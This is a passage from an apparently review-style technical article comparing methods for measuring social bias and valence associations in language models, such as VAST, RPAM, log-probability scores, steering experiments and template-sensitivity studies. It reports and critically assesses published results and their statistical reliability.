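A second experiment, using only GPT-Neo, varies the order of the group words for five of the pairs: race, sex, religion, gender identity and sexual orientation. Choosing one word from each pair gives 32 combinations, and each can be ordered in 120 ways, for a total of 3,840 phrases. The researchers ranked the phrases by the valence of "person" and counted how often each group word appeared in the top and bottom 10%, or 384 phrases each. A word with no influence would appear in about half of the phrases in each set.

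| Word | Most pleasant 10% | Least pleasant 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Heterosexual | 93.8% | 0.3% |
| Homosexual | 6.3% | 99.7% |
| Cisgender | 70.1% | 6.8% |
| Transgender | 29.9% | 93.2% |
| Christian | 65.1% | 49.2% |
| Muslim | 34.9% | 50.8% |
| Black | 63.5% | 45.1% |
| White | 36.5% | 54.9% |
| Female | 52.9% | 48.4% |
| Male | 47.1% | 51.6% |

All but one of the 384 least pleasant phrases contain "homosexual". The result covers every word order, so the fixed order of the first experiment can't have produced GPT-Neo's effect for sexual orientation. This is the study's best evidence of bias against a group, and it comes from the model that passed all three controls. The percentages make the effect look larger than a *d* of .64 does, partly because this experiment has only five sources of variation and partly because small differences in the average become large ones at the extremes.

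For religion, however, the two experiments gave opposite results. In the twelve-word phrases, "Muslim" made "person" slightly more pleasant than "Christian" did (*d* = −.15), but "Christian" is nearly twice as common among the most pleasant five-word phrases. Both experiments used the same model, valence direction and two words, and differed only in the surrounding words and their order. An effect this small can evidently change sign even within one model.

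The ranking does not require an opposing word, so a tester could use it for groups with no obvious opposite. In the researchers' chart of the first experiment, GPT-Neo's "person" falls on the unpleasant side of zero with all 24 group words, including "affluent" and "smart". This does not show that "person" is unpleasant in absolute terms, because the projection leaves out the classifier's offset *b*. Its zero is therefore not the boundary between pleasant and unpleasant words, and only comparisons between phrases are meaningful.

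### The same test in newer models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, applied the method to four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. They used the same polar words, type of classifier and twelve pairs. On the Bellezza lexicon, the valence direction reached correlations of .87 in Llama 3.1, .86 in Llama 3, .84 in Mistral and .75 in Qwen2.5. These figures are for the last piece of each split word. Averaging the pieces gave .63 to .80, and the first piece gave .37 to .71, so VAST's finding about last pieces also holds in much larger models.

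Zhang and colleagues mainly studied what happens when a model reconsiders a description. The model first judged whether a person described by twelve adjectives fitted common expectations. The researchers then told it to review its understanding, repeated the description, and compared the valence of "person" before and after. The variance of the projections across all descriptions fell by an average of 73% to 88%, depending on the model, which they interpret as a broad reduction in bias.

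Their second measure, the effect size *d* for each pair, provides much weaker support for this. Its absolute value fell in 69.5% of cases in Qwen2.5 but in only 52.9% in Llama 3.1, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The two results are compatible because *d* is a ratio. If every projection moves halfway towards the average, the variance drops by 75% but every *d* stays the same. In Llama 3.1, reconsideration seems to have shrunk all the differences, including legitimate ones such as that between "smart" and "stupid", while barely changing the relative strength of the biases.

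Some of the shrinkage may come from the longer conversation, since by the second description "person" follows a lot of text that is the same every time. The variance fell by 55% to 82% even without explicit guidance against bias. In every model, some biases also grew. The researchers tested those changes by resampling matched pairs of descriptions, which is more cautious than quoting *p*-values of 10⁻³⁰ but still relies on one word per group. They present the effect sizes as box plots, so the table above can't include these four models.

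Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, also test social groups in recent models, but without a learned direction. They describe each sentence by its cosine similarity to 1,000 neutral sentences, then measure whether sentences about a group lie closer to positive sentences, such as "This person is trustworthy", or to negative ones. They do this before and after further training and report the change. Because the original model is the reference, they don't have to decide where neutral lies, but they also can't assess a model on its own. They found that the method detects when a model as a whole has become more biased, but not which groups are affected.

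### Valence directions without social groups

Most other recent work finds valence directions without training a classifier on polar words. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the differences between ten pairs of opposites for each scale. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) subtracts the average vector of negative passages from that of positive ones to study whether valence affects a model's choices. According to *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), researchers extracted 171 emotion vectors from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the vectors differed mainly in valence and arousal.

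*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* provides the broadest check against human ratings. The researchers started with 211,225 short texts labelled with 27 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's vectors over its texts and subtracted the average for neutral texts. They then found the principal components of the 27 resulting vectors and used a regression to combine them into the direction that best matched the model's own valence ratings of the emotions. Using human ratings instead produced almost the same direction, with a cosine above .90 between the two at every layer.

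Projecting a large lexicon onto this direction in Llama 3.1 gave the .71 correlation with human ratings mentioned earlier. Zhang and colleagues report a higher correlation of .87 for the same model, but the .71 is more convincing because the direction came from whole texts instead of words in the lexicon, and the lexicon is not restricted to extreme words. Adding the direction to the model's internal vectors made its writing more positive, and subtracting it made the writing more negative, by about .75 points each way on a five-point scale. The direction therefore has some influence on what the model writes, which a correlation alone can't establish.

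Unlike the SVC method, the study also separates valence from arousal. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) argues that training on positive and negative labels mixes the two. The polar words make this more likely, because the unpleasant list includes intense words such as "murder", "assault" and "crash", while the pleasant list has calmer ones such as "gentle", "peace" and "rainbow". A group word could look unpleasant partly because it appears in high-arousal text.

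Valence directions also differ between models. Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, derived one from nine emotional stories in each of 14 models. The average correlation between directions was .995 among six sizes of Qwen3 but .585 between model families. Three older small models had no detectable valence direction by this method. Some of the disagreement in the twelve-pair table may therefore come from differences in the valence directions and not from what the models associate with each group. Running the test on several models from one family would help separate these two causes.

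A single direction may also be too simple to represent valence. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) gave three small chat models prompts with good, bad and neutral news on the same topic, such as being accepted by a PhD programme, being rejected by it, or receiving an email about it. He copied internal vectors from the good-news or bad-news prompt into the neutral one, one layer at a time, and recorded which layer changed the model's response most. That layer was 14% to 27% of the way through the model for bad news and 53% to 66% for good news. Venkatesh concludes that positive and negative valence are separate processes, not two ends of one axis.

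The difference in depth is clear in all three models, but his other results fit a single axis fairly well. Adding the good-news direction made at least 92% of neutral prompts more positive, and subtracting it made 70% to 84% more negative. The separate bad-news direction had weak effects in two models and the opposite of the expected effect in the third. His response scale is also lopsided, because its "negative" words are mostly flat ones such as "okay", "noted" and "fine".

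Neither Venkatesh nor *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* tests social groups, so their results support the idea of a valence direction but don't show that it measures bias correctly. If good and bad associations do emerge at different layers, a tester who reads "person" only in the top layer could miss a negative association that was strong in earlier layers but faded in later ones. Learning a direction at every layer and reporting the group effects at each one would reveal this without requiring additional sentences.

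## Tests based on next-word probabilities, and the link to what models write

A tester can avoid choosing a layer by using the model's predictions instead of its vectors. A language model assigns a probability to every next word or word fragment, so the tester can end a prompt just after "Jamal" and compare how likely the model is to continue with "love" and with "filth". This approach doesn't need cosine similarity, a correction for dominant directions or a rule for combining the pieces of a split name. It is also closer to testing what the model writes, because the model produces text by picking words according to these probabilities.

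### Filling in a blank

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, developed an early version for BERT, which learns by predicting words hidden from a sentence. To test whether BERT associates "programmer" with men, they gave it "___ is a programmer" and recorded the probability of "he" in the blank. A high probability might only mean that BERT expects "he" in most sentences of this shape. They therefore hid "programmer" as well and recorded the probability of "he" in "___ is a ___". The bias score compares "he" and "she" after dividing by these baselines:

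$$\log\frac{p_{\text{he}}}{\pi_{\text{he}}}-\log\frac{p_{\text{she}}}{\pi_{\text{she}}}$$

Here *p* is the probability with the occupation visible and π the probability with it hidden. Suppose "he" has a probability of .60 when "programmer" is visible and .50 when it is hidden, while "she" has .20 and .10. The two logarithms are .18 and .69, so the bias score is −.51. "Programmer" then counts as leaning female, although the model gives "he" three times the probability of "she". The score measures how much the occupation changes the prediction, so it may not match what the model would write.

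Kurita and colleagues ran five of the standard tests on BERT with cosine similarity and with their own score.

| Test | *d*, cosine similarity | *d*, log-probability score |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Race | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Gender, career and family | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| Gender, mathematics and arts | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Gender, science and arts | 0.88 | 0.96 |

All five log-probability effects are significant at the .01 level, and none of the cosine effects are. The two kinds of test use different words, however, which makes the comparison less clear. The cosine tests kept only the target words that BERT does not split into subwords, which left five African-American names. The log-probability tests replaced the names with "black" and "white", in sentences such as "the black person is evil". Ten names can be divided into two groups of five in only 252 ways, so a cosine result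 can reach the .01 level only if the real division is among the three most extreme. The log-probability test shuffles the attribute words, of which there are many more. On race, the cosine effect is larger than the log-probability effect.

Dividing by the baseline also does not remove everything it should. After this correction, Kurita and colleagues found that "he" scored higher than "she" for 80.0% of a list of positive adjectives and 78.9% of a list of negative ones. A measure of attitudes to men and women should give different results for the two lists, so the near-identical percentages look more like a general tendency towards "he" in sentences that describe someone.

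### How RPAM works

GPT-2 and most newer models predict only what comes next, so the attribute word has to come at the end of the prompt. Hodel and colleagues designed the Relative Probability Association Metric (RPAM) for such models. It has two templates, which both stop where the attribute word would follow. The template for single words is *These words are associated: kitten and*. The template for longer phrases puts the target inside a quoted sentence, as in *This sentence and this word are associated: "This is kitten" and "*.

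For a target *t*, the model produces a raw score *z*(*v*, *t*) for each word *v* in the full set of attribute words *C*. In a valence test, *C* holds the 50 polar words. The softmax function turns these scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$p(v,t)=\frac{e^{z(v,t)}}{\sum_{u\in C}e^{z(u,t)}}$$

The model uses the same function to calculate its ordinary next-word probabilities, but sums over its whole vocabulary instead of only the attribute words. For an attribute word that the model doesn't split, *p*(*v*, *t*) is therefore the word's ordinary probability divided by the combined probability of all the attribute words. For "love", for example, it is the chance that the next word is "love", given that it is one of the 50 attribute words. The valence score is the average *p*(*v*, *t*) for the pleasant words minus the average for the unpleasant words.

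The following example has three targets, four attribute words and invented probabilities.

| Target | love | peace | filth | murder | Total | Difference in means, before normalising | Valence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitten | 0.20% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.30% | 0.09 points | .30 |
| window | 1.00% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 2.50% | 0.25 points | .10 |
| corpse | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.06% | 0.20% | −0.06 points | −.30 |

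For "kitten", the two pleasant words account for .24 of the .30, or 80%, an average of 40% each. The unpleasant words average 10% each, so the valence score is .40 − .10 = .30. Before normalisation, "window" looks like the most pleasant of the three, because the model is more likely to follow it with any of the four words. Dividing by the total removes that difference.

If the two lists are equally long, the valence score depends only on the combined share of the pleasant words. With 25 words in each list and a pleasant share of *P*, the score is (2*P* − 1)/25. A few common words, such as "love" and "death", can therefore determine most of the score, while "diploma" has little effect. SC-WEAT weights every polar word equally in its average.

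To compare two groups, Hodel and colleagues replace the cosines in the WEAT effect size with these shares. Split names don't complicate the calculation, because the name is only part of the prompt. For a split attribute word, they multiply the share of its first piece by the average probability of the remaining pieces, but GPT-2 splits only about 5% of the words in the ten tests. The model may still have learned little about a rare name, and RPAM doesn't correct for this.

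### Agreement with human associations

Hodel and colleagues tested the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and two models with seven billion parameters, Mistral-7B and its chat version, Mistral-7B-Instruct. All ten standard tests gave a positive effect in all three models, so RPAM found all ten human biases in each. Hodel and colleagues report this as an F1 score of 1.0, compared with .82 for VAST and .5 for a random classifier. But all ten biases count as real in this exercise, so false positives are impossible, and a method that found five of the ten by chance would score .67.

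Their printed word lists also differ slightly from the 2017 ones. The age test uses the 25-word polar lists, while the original used eight words on each side. This was the test whose effect disappeared in word2vec in 2017, so it would be useful to know whether RPAM's result holds with the shorter lists.

The Bellezza ratings are better evidence because they allow a comparison for each word. In GPT-2, the Pearson correlation between the valence scores and the human ratings was .79 with the single-word template and .85 with the phrase template. Without normalisation, the correlations were −.37 and .02. The difference in raw probabilities is therefore useless as a measure of valence in this model, but dividing it by the total makes it a good one.

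Hodel and colleagues describe the version without normalisation as akin to the score that Kurita and colleagues introduced. The resemblance is loose, because the earlier score divides by a baseline probability and the unnormalised version does not. The failure of the unnormalised version is therefore weak evidence of how the earlier score would do on the same words. Dividing by the baseline adjusts for how common the predicted word is, while softmax adjusts for how likely the model is to produce any attribute word after a given target.

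RPAM appears to outperform VAST on these ratings because it is compared with VAST's top-layer score instead of its .87 at layer 8. With the layer 8 score, the two methods are about equal on valence in GPT-2, since a gap of .02 over 399 words is well within sampling error. RPAM does have a practical advantage, since users don't have to choose a layer or a number of components to remove.

It replaces those choices with the choice of a template, which Hodel and colleagues made using the same kind of data on which they report results. They started from a prompt that others had found to work well for predicting antonyms, then tried variations on GPT-2. They judged the variations by agreement with WordSim-353 and valence lexica, and by effect sizes on the ten association tests. GPT-2's perfect result on those tests is therefore partly due to this selection. The Mistral results are more convincing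 because the templates were selected on a different model, though the words are the same.

The wording can also skew the scores of words that English often joins to their opposites with "and", as in "war and peace" or "sickness and health". A model that completes "These words are associated: war and" with "peace" raises the pleasantness score of "war". The validation does not examine this effect. Such pairs are evidently not common enough to spoil the correlation over 399 words, but they could still affect the score of a single word. Scoring words with well-known opposites separately would show how large the effect is.

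### Sensitivity to the template

Switching between the two templates can change the correlations considerably. All the figures below are Spearman correlations with human ratings. In the last two columns, the target is five random Bellezza words joined by "and", and the human rating is the average of the five words' ratings.

| Model | WordSim-353, word template | WordSim-353, phrase template | Bellezza, word template | Bellezza, phrase template | Five words, word template | Five words, phrase template |
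|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | .78 | .67 | .71 | .56 | .44 | .77 |
| Mistral-7B | .65 | .77 | .70 | .73 | .79 | .79 |
| GPT-2 | .57 | .74 | .67 | .72 | .71 | .79 |

(Another table in the paper swaps some of the figures for the two Mistral models, which is why Mistral-7B-Instruct's .71 also appears as .70.)

On the Bellezza words, Mistral-7B-Instruct's associations have the highest correlation with human ratings of the three models when the word template is used and the lowest when the phrase template is used, so the choice of template changes which model ranks first. The recommendation to use one template for words and the other for phrases suits Mistral-7B-Instruct, but the other two models do better on single words with the phrase template. Neither template was consistently better in three further models, whose Pearson correlations with the Bellezza ratings with the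 two templates were .88 and .84 for a larger GPT-2, .69 and .75 for a small GPT-Neo, and .69 and .60 for a small T5.

The type of correlation matters too. GPT-2's phrase template gives a Pearson correlation of .85 and a Spearman correlation of .72 on the same words. Because the Bellezza list has few words in the middle of the scale, a method that separates the pleasant words from the unpleasant ones can still have a high Pearson correlation even if it orders the words within each group poorly. The GPT-2 figure comparable to Mistral's .70 is .67, not .79, so the comparison doesn't show that the older model has better associations.

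### Comparing the probabilities with the model's own answers

A third experiment by Hodel and colleagues compared RPAM with text that the same models generated. In one comparison, Mistral-7B-Instruct rated the Bellezza words from 1 to 5. It gave usable answers for 398 words, and these ratings had a Spearman correlation of .73 with RPAM's valence scores.

This correlation of .73 is substantial, but human ratings from 1986 predicted Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers much better (.89) than the model's own probabilities did. Much of the .73 also arises because both RPAM and the model's answers agree with human ratings. If that were all they had in common, their correlation would be about .63 (.71 × .89). The excess amounts to a partial correlation of roughly .3, so RPAM picks up something specific to the model, but not much.

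The other two comparisons used film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which people had labelled as positive or negative. The researchers split RPAM's scores at the median into two equal groups.

| Model and task | Items | Agreement of the model's answers with RPAM | Agreement of the model's answers with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, rating words | 398 | .73 (Spearman) | .89 (Spearman) |
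| Mistral-7B, classifying reviews | 804 | .74 (F1) | .93 (F1) |
| GPT-2 trained on the reviews, classifying reviews | 856 | .92 (F1) | .92 (F1) |

For Mistral-7B, an F1 of .74 on evenly split data means RPAM and the model's answers disagree on about a quarter of the reviews, compared with half for random guessing. The .92 comes from a medium-sized GPT-2 already trained to classify sentiment on this same collection. That training probably also affected which words the model was likely to produce after a positive or negative review, so the result is a poor guide to models without it.

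None of these three tasks, which use ordinary words and film reviews, involves a social group. RPAM's only evidence about social groups comes from the ten association tests, which do not measure behaviour. Hodel and colleagues acknowledge that the associations in the third experiment were non-social, yet they conclude that such measurements can predict a model's biased behaviour. That conclusion does not follow directly from the results, because developers train chat models to treat questions about groups differently from questions about vomit and rainbows.

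In the paper's own example, Mistral-7B-Instruct appears free of gender bias with one published prompt and biased with another, while Mistral-7B shows the opposite pattern. GPT-2's answers to both are too unclear to score. A measure of internal associations can't match both prompts' results, so someone has to decide which behaviour it should predict.

### Evidence from systems built on top of a model

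Well before RPAM, researchers looked for a link between internal associations and behaviour, mostly by building a practical system on top of a set of vectors or a model. They usually call the internal measurement intrinsic and the measurement of the system's behaviour extrinsic. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2021) trained hundreds of models on static embeddings in English and Spanish. They compared WEAT results for the embeddings with the models' bias in two tasks, working out whom a pronoun refers to and detecting hate speech, and found no reliable correlation that held across tasks and languages.

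*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) extended the comparison to 19 contextual models. Its intrinsic measures included CEAT and a log-probability score based on that of Kurita and colleagues. The intrinsic and extrinsic measures did not necessarily correlate, even after the researchers corrected for mismatches between them and for noise in the test data.

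These studies show that the link is unreliable but do not explain why. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) deliberately changed the model to see whether its behaviour changed too. They gave RoBERTa further training, or fine-tuning, on two tasks. The first was to identify which of 28 occupations a person had from their online biography, using more than 400,000 biographies. The second was to flag toxic comments among almost 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

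For occupations, the internal measure was the difference between "she" and "he" on Kurita's score. The behavioural measure was the ratio of how often the classifier recognised an occupation in women's biographies to how often it did in men's. The toxicity task came closer to a valence test. The researchers completed sentences about 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim", with RoBERTa's 20 most probable words, and a separate model rated how negative those words were. The behavioural measure was how often the classifier flagged harmless comments that mentioned each term as toxic.

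Before any intervention, internal and behavioural bias correlated at .43 across the occupations and .59 across the identity terms. If the internal associations had caused the biased behaviour, removing them should have reduced it. Steed and colleagues tried three ways of doing this: they added random noise to RoBERTa's input vectors, applied a published debiasing method at various strengths, and replaced the model with one that had not been trained before the task. Behaviour on the occupation task barely changed. However strongly they debiased the model, the classifier's chance of recognising a surgeon was about 1.3 times as high for men as for women. On the toxicity task, noise and the lack of earlier training reduced the typical bias modestly, but the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing "gay", did not shrink.

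A regression suggested that the fine-tuning data explained most of the original correlation. A drop of .3 in the pronoun score, about what debiasing achieved for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5% in the recognition ratio, while a 10% rise in the proportion of women's biographies in an occupation was associated with a change of 6.5%. On this account, the same cultural patterns appear in both RoBERTa's pretraining text and the biographies, so the two biases resemble each other without one causing the other.

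One of the study's results complicates this explanation. When the researchers rebalanced the biographies so that each occupation had as many women as men, the classifier's biases stayed almost the same (the biases before and after correlated at .94). The proportion of women is evidently only a stand-in for whatever in the biographies causes the gap, perhaps differences in how people describe male and female surgeons. The experiment is good evidence that editing a model's internal associations does not fix a classifier trained on biased examples, but weaker evidence about what would fix it.

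It also concerns a way of using models that is now less common. Fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of labelled examples can replace a model's earlier associations. Someone who asks a chat model for a story does no such training, so its earlier associations affect the output more directly. The link between a model's associations and what it writes may therefore be closer in chat models.

### Bedtime stories, user profiles and language exercises

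In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) tested this expectation for gender and occupation. They call standard bias tests "trick tests" because the prompts are artificial and short, and contrast them with evaluations based on realistic use and tangible effects (RUTEd).

Their short test gives the model an occupation and the word "is", as in "accountant is", and adds up the next-word probabilities of eleven male words and, separately, of eleven female words. It then divides each sum by the total of the two, so the male and female shares add up to 1. In the realistic tests, the model writes a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have that occupation, a profile of a typical user of a product, or a short paragraph for someone learning English. The researchers used 40 occupations, half of them mostly male and half mostly female. They generated 30 or 64 texts, depending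 on the model, for each occupation in each setting, and classified each text by its pronouns.

They calculated three measures for every test. Neutrality is the average size of the gap between male and female results, regardless of which is larger. Skew is the average tendency towards male results, and stereotype is the tendency to match the majority gender in each occupation. The table shows how well the short test predicted the ranking of seven Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM models in each realistic setting.

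| Setting | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −.07 | .57 | .36 |
| User profiles | −.25 | .54 | −.36 |
| English exercises | .18 | −.39 | .54 |

The nine rank correlations average .12. None is significant, but with seven models a rank correlation must reach about .79 to be significant at the .05 level. The .57 for skew in bedtime stories has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −.3 to .9, so the table is compatible with anything from no link to a strong one. A second analysis by Lum and colleagues is stronger evidence because it compares 40 occupations within the Llama 2 models, instead of seven models. It also found no useful correlation between the short test and the longer texts.

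Bias in one realistic setting did not predict bias in another either. The average rank correlations were .04 between stories and profiles, .06 between stories and exercises, and .18 between profiles and exercises. No internal measure could have predicted all three well, because the behaviours had so little in common. The short test may be less of a problem than the assumption that a model has one overall level of gender bias.

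Hodel and colleagues suggest that RPAM agreed with its models' answers because it uses relative probabilities, whereas earlier measures used absolute ones and predicted behaviour poorly. But the short test that Lum and her co-authors used is also relative, since it divides by the total for male and female words. It still failed to predict behaviour, so normalisation alone is not enough.

Other differences between the studies may explain the contrast. RPAM's behavioural test measures nearly the same judgement in two ways, first through continuation words and then through a rating, whereas writing a bedtime story is a different task from completing "accountant is". Hardly anyone writes "accountant is he", so the probabilities in the short test may also be mostly noise. The RPAM study tested whether a word that scores as pleasant in one model also gets a pleasant rating from that model, while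 Lum and colleagues mainly tested whether the model with the highest bias score also writes the most biased texts. A measure could rank words accurately within every model without showing which model writes the most biased texts.

### Changing valence inside a model and observing its choices

All the studies of social bias above except the one by Steed and colleagues rely on correlations. The 2026 paper *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* instead adds valence to a model's internal vectors and measures the effect on a later choice.

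The researchers derived each model's valence direction from passages about positive states, such as relief, and negative ones, such as dread. They then removed from that direction the top ten principal components of a set of neutral passages, a step that resembles nullification.

In each session, the model wrote six short passages about each of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". While the model worked on the passages about one of the zones, the researchers added the valence direction to its vectors (steering). They then turned steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. They measured its choice by the difference between the log probabilities of the two names, so this test also relies on next-word probabilities.

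A more positive dose made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, but possibly only because steering had also made the passages about the zone more cheerful. In a second version, the model therefore wrote all its passages without steering, and the researchers applied steering only while it reprocessed the finished text. The words were now identical in every condition, and only the cache differed, meaning the stored results of earlier processing that a model uses as it continues. The effect remained, at about the same size as the hidden part of the effect in the first version.

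The main results come from OLMo-2-32B, an open model, with 300 sessions in the first version and 160 in the second. The effect also appeared in four of six other models, all except Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. Random directions of the same strength had much smaller effects, as did directions for contrasts such as indoor versus outdoor or fast versus slow. When the question asked which zone to avoid, the effect reversed in every model that had shown it.

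OLMo's developers have published versions of the model from successive stages of its training. In the version trained only on ordinary text, hidden valence had almost no effect on choice. The effect grew mainly during preference optimisation, a later stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The valence direction hardly changed between stages, with cosines close to 1. Two versions of a model can therefore represent valence in nearly the same way but differ greatly in how much it affects their choices. Tests like VAST, which examine only the vectors, could miss that difference entirely.

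Another result bears on how valence attaches to a name. For three models, the researchers rewrote the passages so that someone called Maya had visited the zones. Steering during her visits changed the model's own choice about as much as steering during the model's visits, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99. The valence seems to have become a property of the zone that anyone choosing could use. The researchers do not claim that the models experience anything.

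The study is good evidence that internal valence can cause a change in behaviour, but its relevance to social bias is limited. The zones are meaningless labels, whereas the model has learned a great deal about groups of people and has had safety training on them. The valence is also artificial, and the researchers set the maximum dose near the highest level at which a model still wrote coherent text. The natural difference between two first names may be far too small to have a comparable effect. Researchers could test this by measuring the difference between the names along the valence direction and using it as the dose.

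### Which models outsiders can test

The methods differ in how much access they require.

| Method | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| VAST and valence directions | The model's internal vectors, for VAST at every layer |
| Steering | The ability to change those vectors while the model runs |
| RPAM and the score by Kurita and colleagues | The probabilities of particular words |
| Stories, ratings and other written answers | Text only |

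Anyone can run all of these tests on models whose weights are available for download, such as GPT-2, Mistral-7B, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a company's service, so they cannot get its internal vectors and often cannot get its word probabilities either. Hodel and colleagues say RPAM cannot run on GPT-4 for this reason. Lum and colleagues could not run their short test on GPT-4 or Mixtral because the services they used did not supply next-word probabilities, so those two models appear only in the comparisons between realistic settings.

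Partial access would not necessarily help, because RPAM needs the probabilities of all 50 polar words, including "filth" and "vomit", however small they are. A service might report the probabilities of only the few most likely next words, and after "These words are associated: Emily and" these would probably be other names.

Hodel and colleagues encourage companies to open their models at least enough for research. As an alternative, they suggest training an open model to imitate a closed one and testing the copy. But the copy learns only from the original's answers, and two models can give the same answers for different internal reasons. If the original has learned to avoid biased statements but keeps the underlying associations, the copy may not learn those associations, and any that the tester finds may come from the copy's own earlier training. The method would first have to be checked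 by copying an open model, so that the tester can compare the associations in the copy and the original directly.

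## Whether results hold across prompts, word lists, models and languages

Every method described so far leaves some choices to the tester, and many results changed when someone chose differently. Some of those changes come from faults in the measurement, while others may reflect real differences between models or cultures. The interpretation depends on whether the tester varied the sentence around the word, the words that stand for a concept, the model or the language.

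Whether a result holds also depends on whether it is a VAST score or a bias result. A tester can check a VAST score against human ratings, but for a bias result can only see whether different versions of the test agree.

| What varies | A VAST score passes if | A bias result passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the sentence | It changes by a few hundredths at most | The direction is the same in nearly every wording, and the spread is small next to the effect |
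| Word lists | It stays high with other polar words and on a fresh set of rated words | A second list of names and a second list of polar words give a similar effect |
| Model | Each model scores well at a layer that the tester chose on separate words | Each model passes the tests on flowers and weapons; the effects themselves may differ |
| Language | It stays high against ratings by speakers of that language | The words mean the same to those speakers; the effects themselves may differ |

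Changing a prompt from "This is Jamal" to "That is Jamal" leaves the model unchanged, so an effect that reverses between the two wordings is not a stable property of the name. If two models give opposite effects, however, both results may be correct, because the models themselves may differ.

### Rewording the sentence

In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) manually rewrote templates from four published bias tests. They changed the tense, switched between active and passive voice, swapped in synonyms or added harmless phrases. A small group of language researchers voted on which versions to keep. They ran the tests on RoBERTa, after fine-tuning it for three of the four.

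One test compares how positive a sentence seems when it is about a man and when it is about a woman, using templates such as "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTIONAL STATE]". Rewording the templates changed whether the difference was significant more often than it changed the direction. In 28 of 40 rewordings of seven templates, the sentences about men scored significantly higher; the sentences about women did in only one. Thirteen rewordings led to a different verdict from the original: nine lost a significant difference, three gained one and one reversed.

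Results were less stable on another test, in which a model classifies whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The doctor bought a bagel" doesn't establish whether "The man bought a bagel" is true, so the correct answer is that it can't be determined. The gap between women and men in how often RoBERTa answered correctly was −.114 with the original template and .175 with a passive version.

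The largest changes came in the test that uses Kurita and colleagues' log-probability score. In this test, Seshadri and colleagues counted how many positive and negative traits RoBERTa associated more with male words than with female words.

| Template | Positive traits leaning male | Negative traits leaning male | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARGET is ATTRIBUTE | 21.7% | 21.1% | 0.6 |
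| TARGET was ATTRIBUTE | 66.5% | 71.0% | −4.4 |
| TARGET can be described as ATTRIBUTE | 6.1% | 2.7% | 3.4 |

Changing "is" to "was" in the template makes a model that linked most traits with women link most of them with men. Seshadri and colleagues rightly conclude that a single template does not reliably measure a model's gender associations.

But the two percentages rise and fall together. A valence test depends on the difference between them, which varies by only about 8 points, while the percentages vary by more than 60. As in BERT, the score seems mostly to reflect a general preference for one sex, which changes with the wording. WEAT also subtracts one list of attributes from the other, so it should cancel much of this shift. The remaining difference is small and changes sign, so these three templates show no consistent tendency to associate either sex more with pleasantness.

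Rewording can also change which model looks more biased. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (Selvam, Dev and colleagues, 2022) altered Winogender, a set of sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, such as an engineer and a client. The bias score is the share of sentences in which the model picks a different person when "she" replaces "he". On the original sentences, a system built on SpanBERT looked less biased than UnifiedQA, a small question-answering model. Adding an adjective before the occupation, or a clause such as "who just returned from the beach" after the other person, reversed that ranking.

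They also negated the verbs in the bagel test. This cut the measured bias of an older ELMo-based model from 41.64 to 13.40 and reversed its bias ranking relative to a RoBERTa-based model.

Part of the problem is that these scores reflect poor language understanding as well as bias. The Winogender score ignores whether the model's answers are correct, so a model that guesses will often switch answers between "he" and "she" and look biased. Selvam and colleagues also mention that some models tend to link a pronoun to the nearest person, so lengthening a sentence can change their answers.

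### How neutral are the neutral templates?

The templates in those studies carry meaning, whereas VAST runs its bias tests in a bleached sentence. Delobelle and colleagues tested whether bleached sentences are interchangeable. They drew 20 random sets of occupations, measured the gender bias of each set with 11 templates, and correlated the results. Nine of the templates were supposedly neutral and should have ranked the 20 sets in much the same order.

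Results from these nine templates correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively, when the researchers used the vector of the special marker that opens BERT's input. Even "There is the WORD" and "The WORD is there", which contain the same words, had a slightly negative correlation. The results agreed better when the researchers used the word's own vector, as VAST does.

The experiment may be too severe a test. All 20 sets came from the same list of occupations, so their true levels of bias may hardly differ, and scores from even two good templates would then correlate weakly. With only 20 sets, a correlation also has to reach about .44 to be significant. The templates could rank the sets differently by bias and still all show that, on average, the mostly male occupations lie nearer to male words.

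Delobelle and colleagues also measured neutrality. They put a blank in each template and compared the model's predictions for the blank with those for "This is the ___", using relative entropy, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. For gendered words, seven of the other eight "neutral" templates were at most .22 from this baseline. The eighth, "The ___ is a ___", was at .83, further than a control sentence about a skilled nurse (.72). Some bleached templates are therefore close to neutral about gender, but a tester has to check each one.

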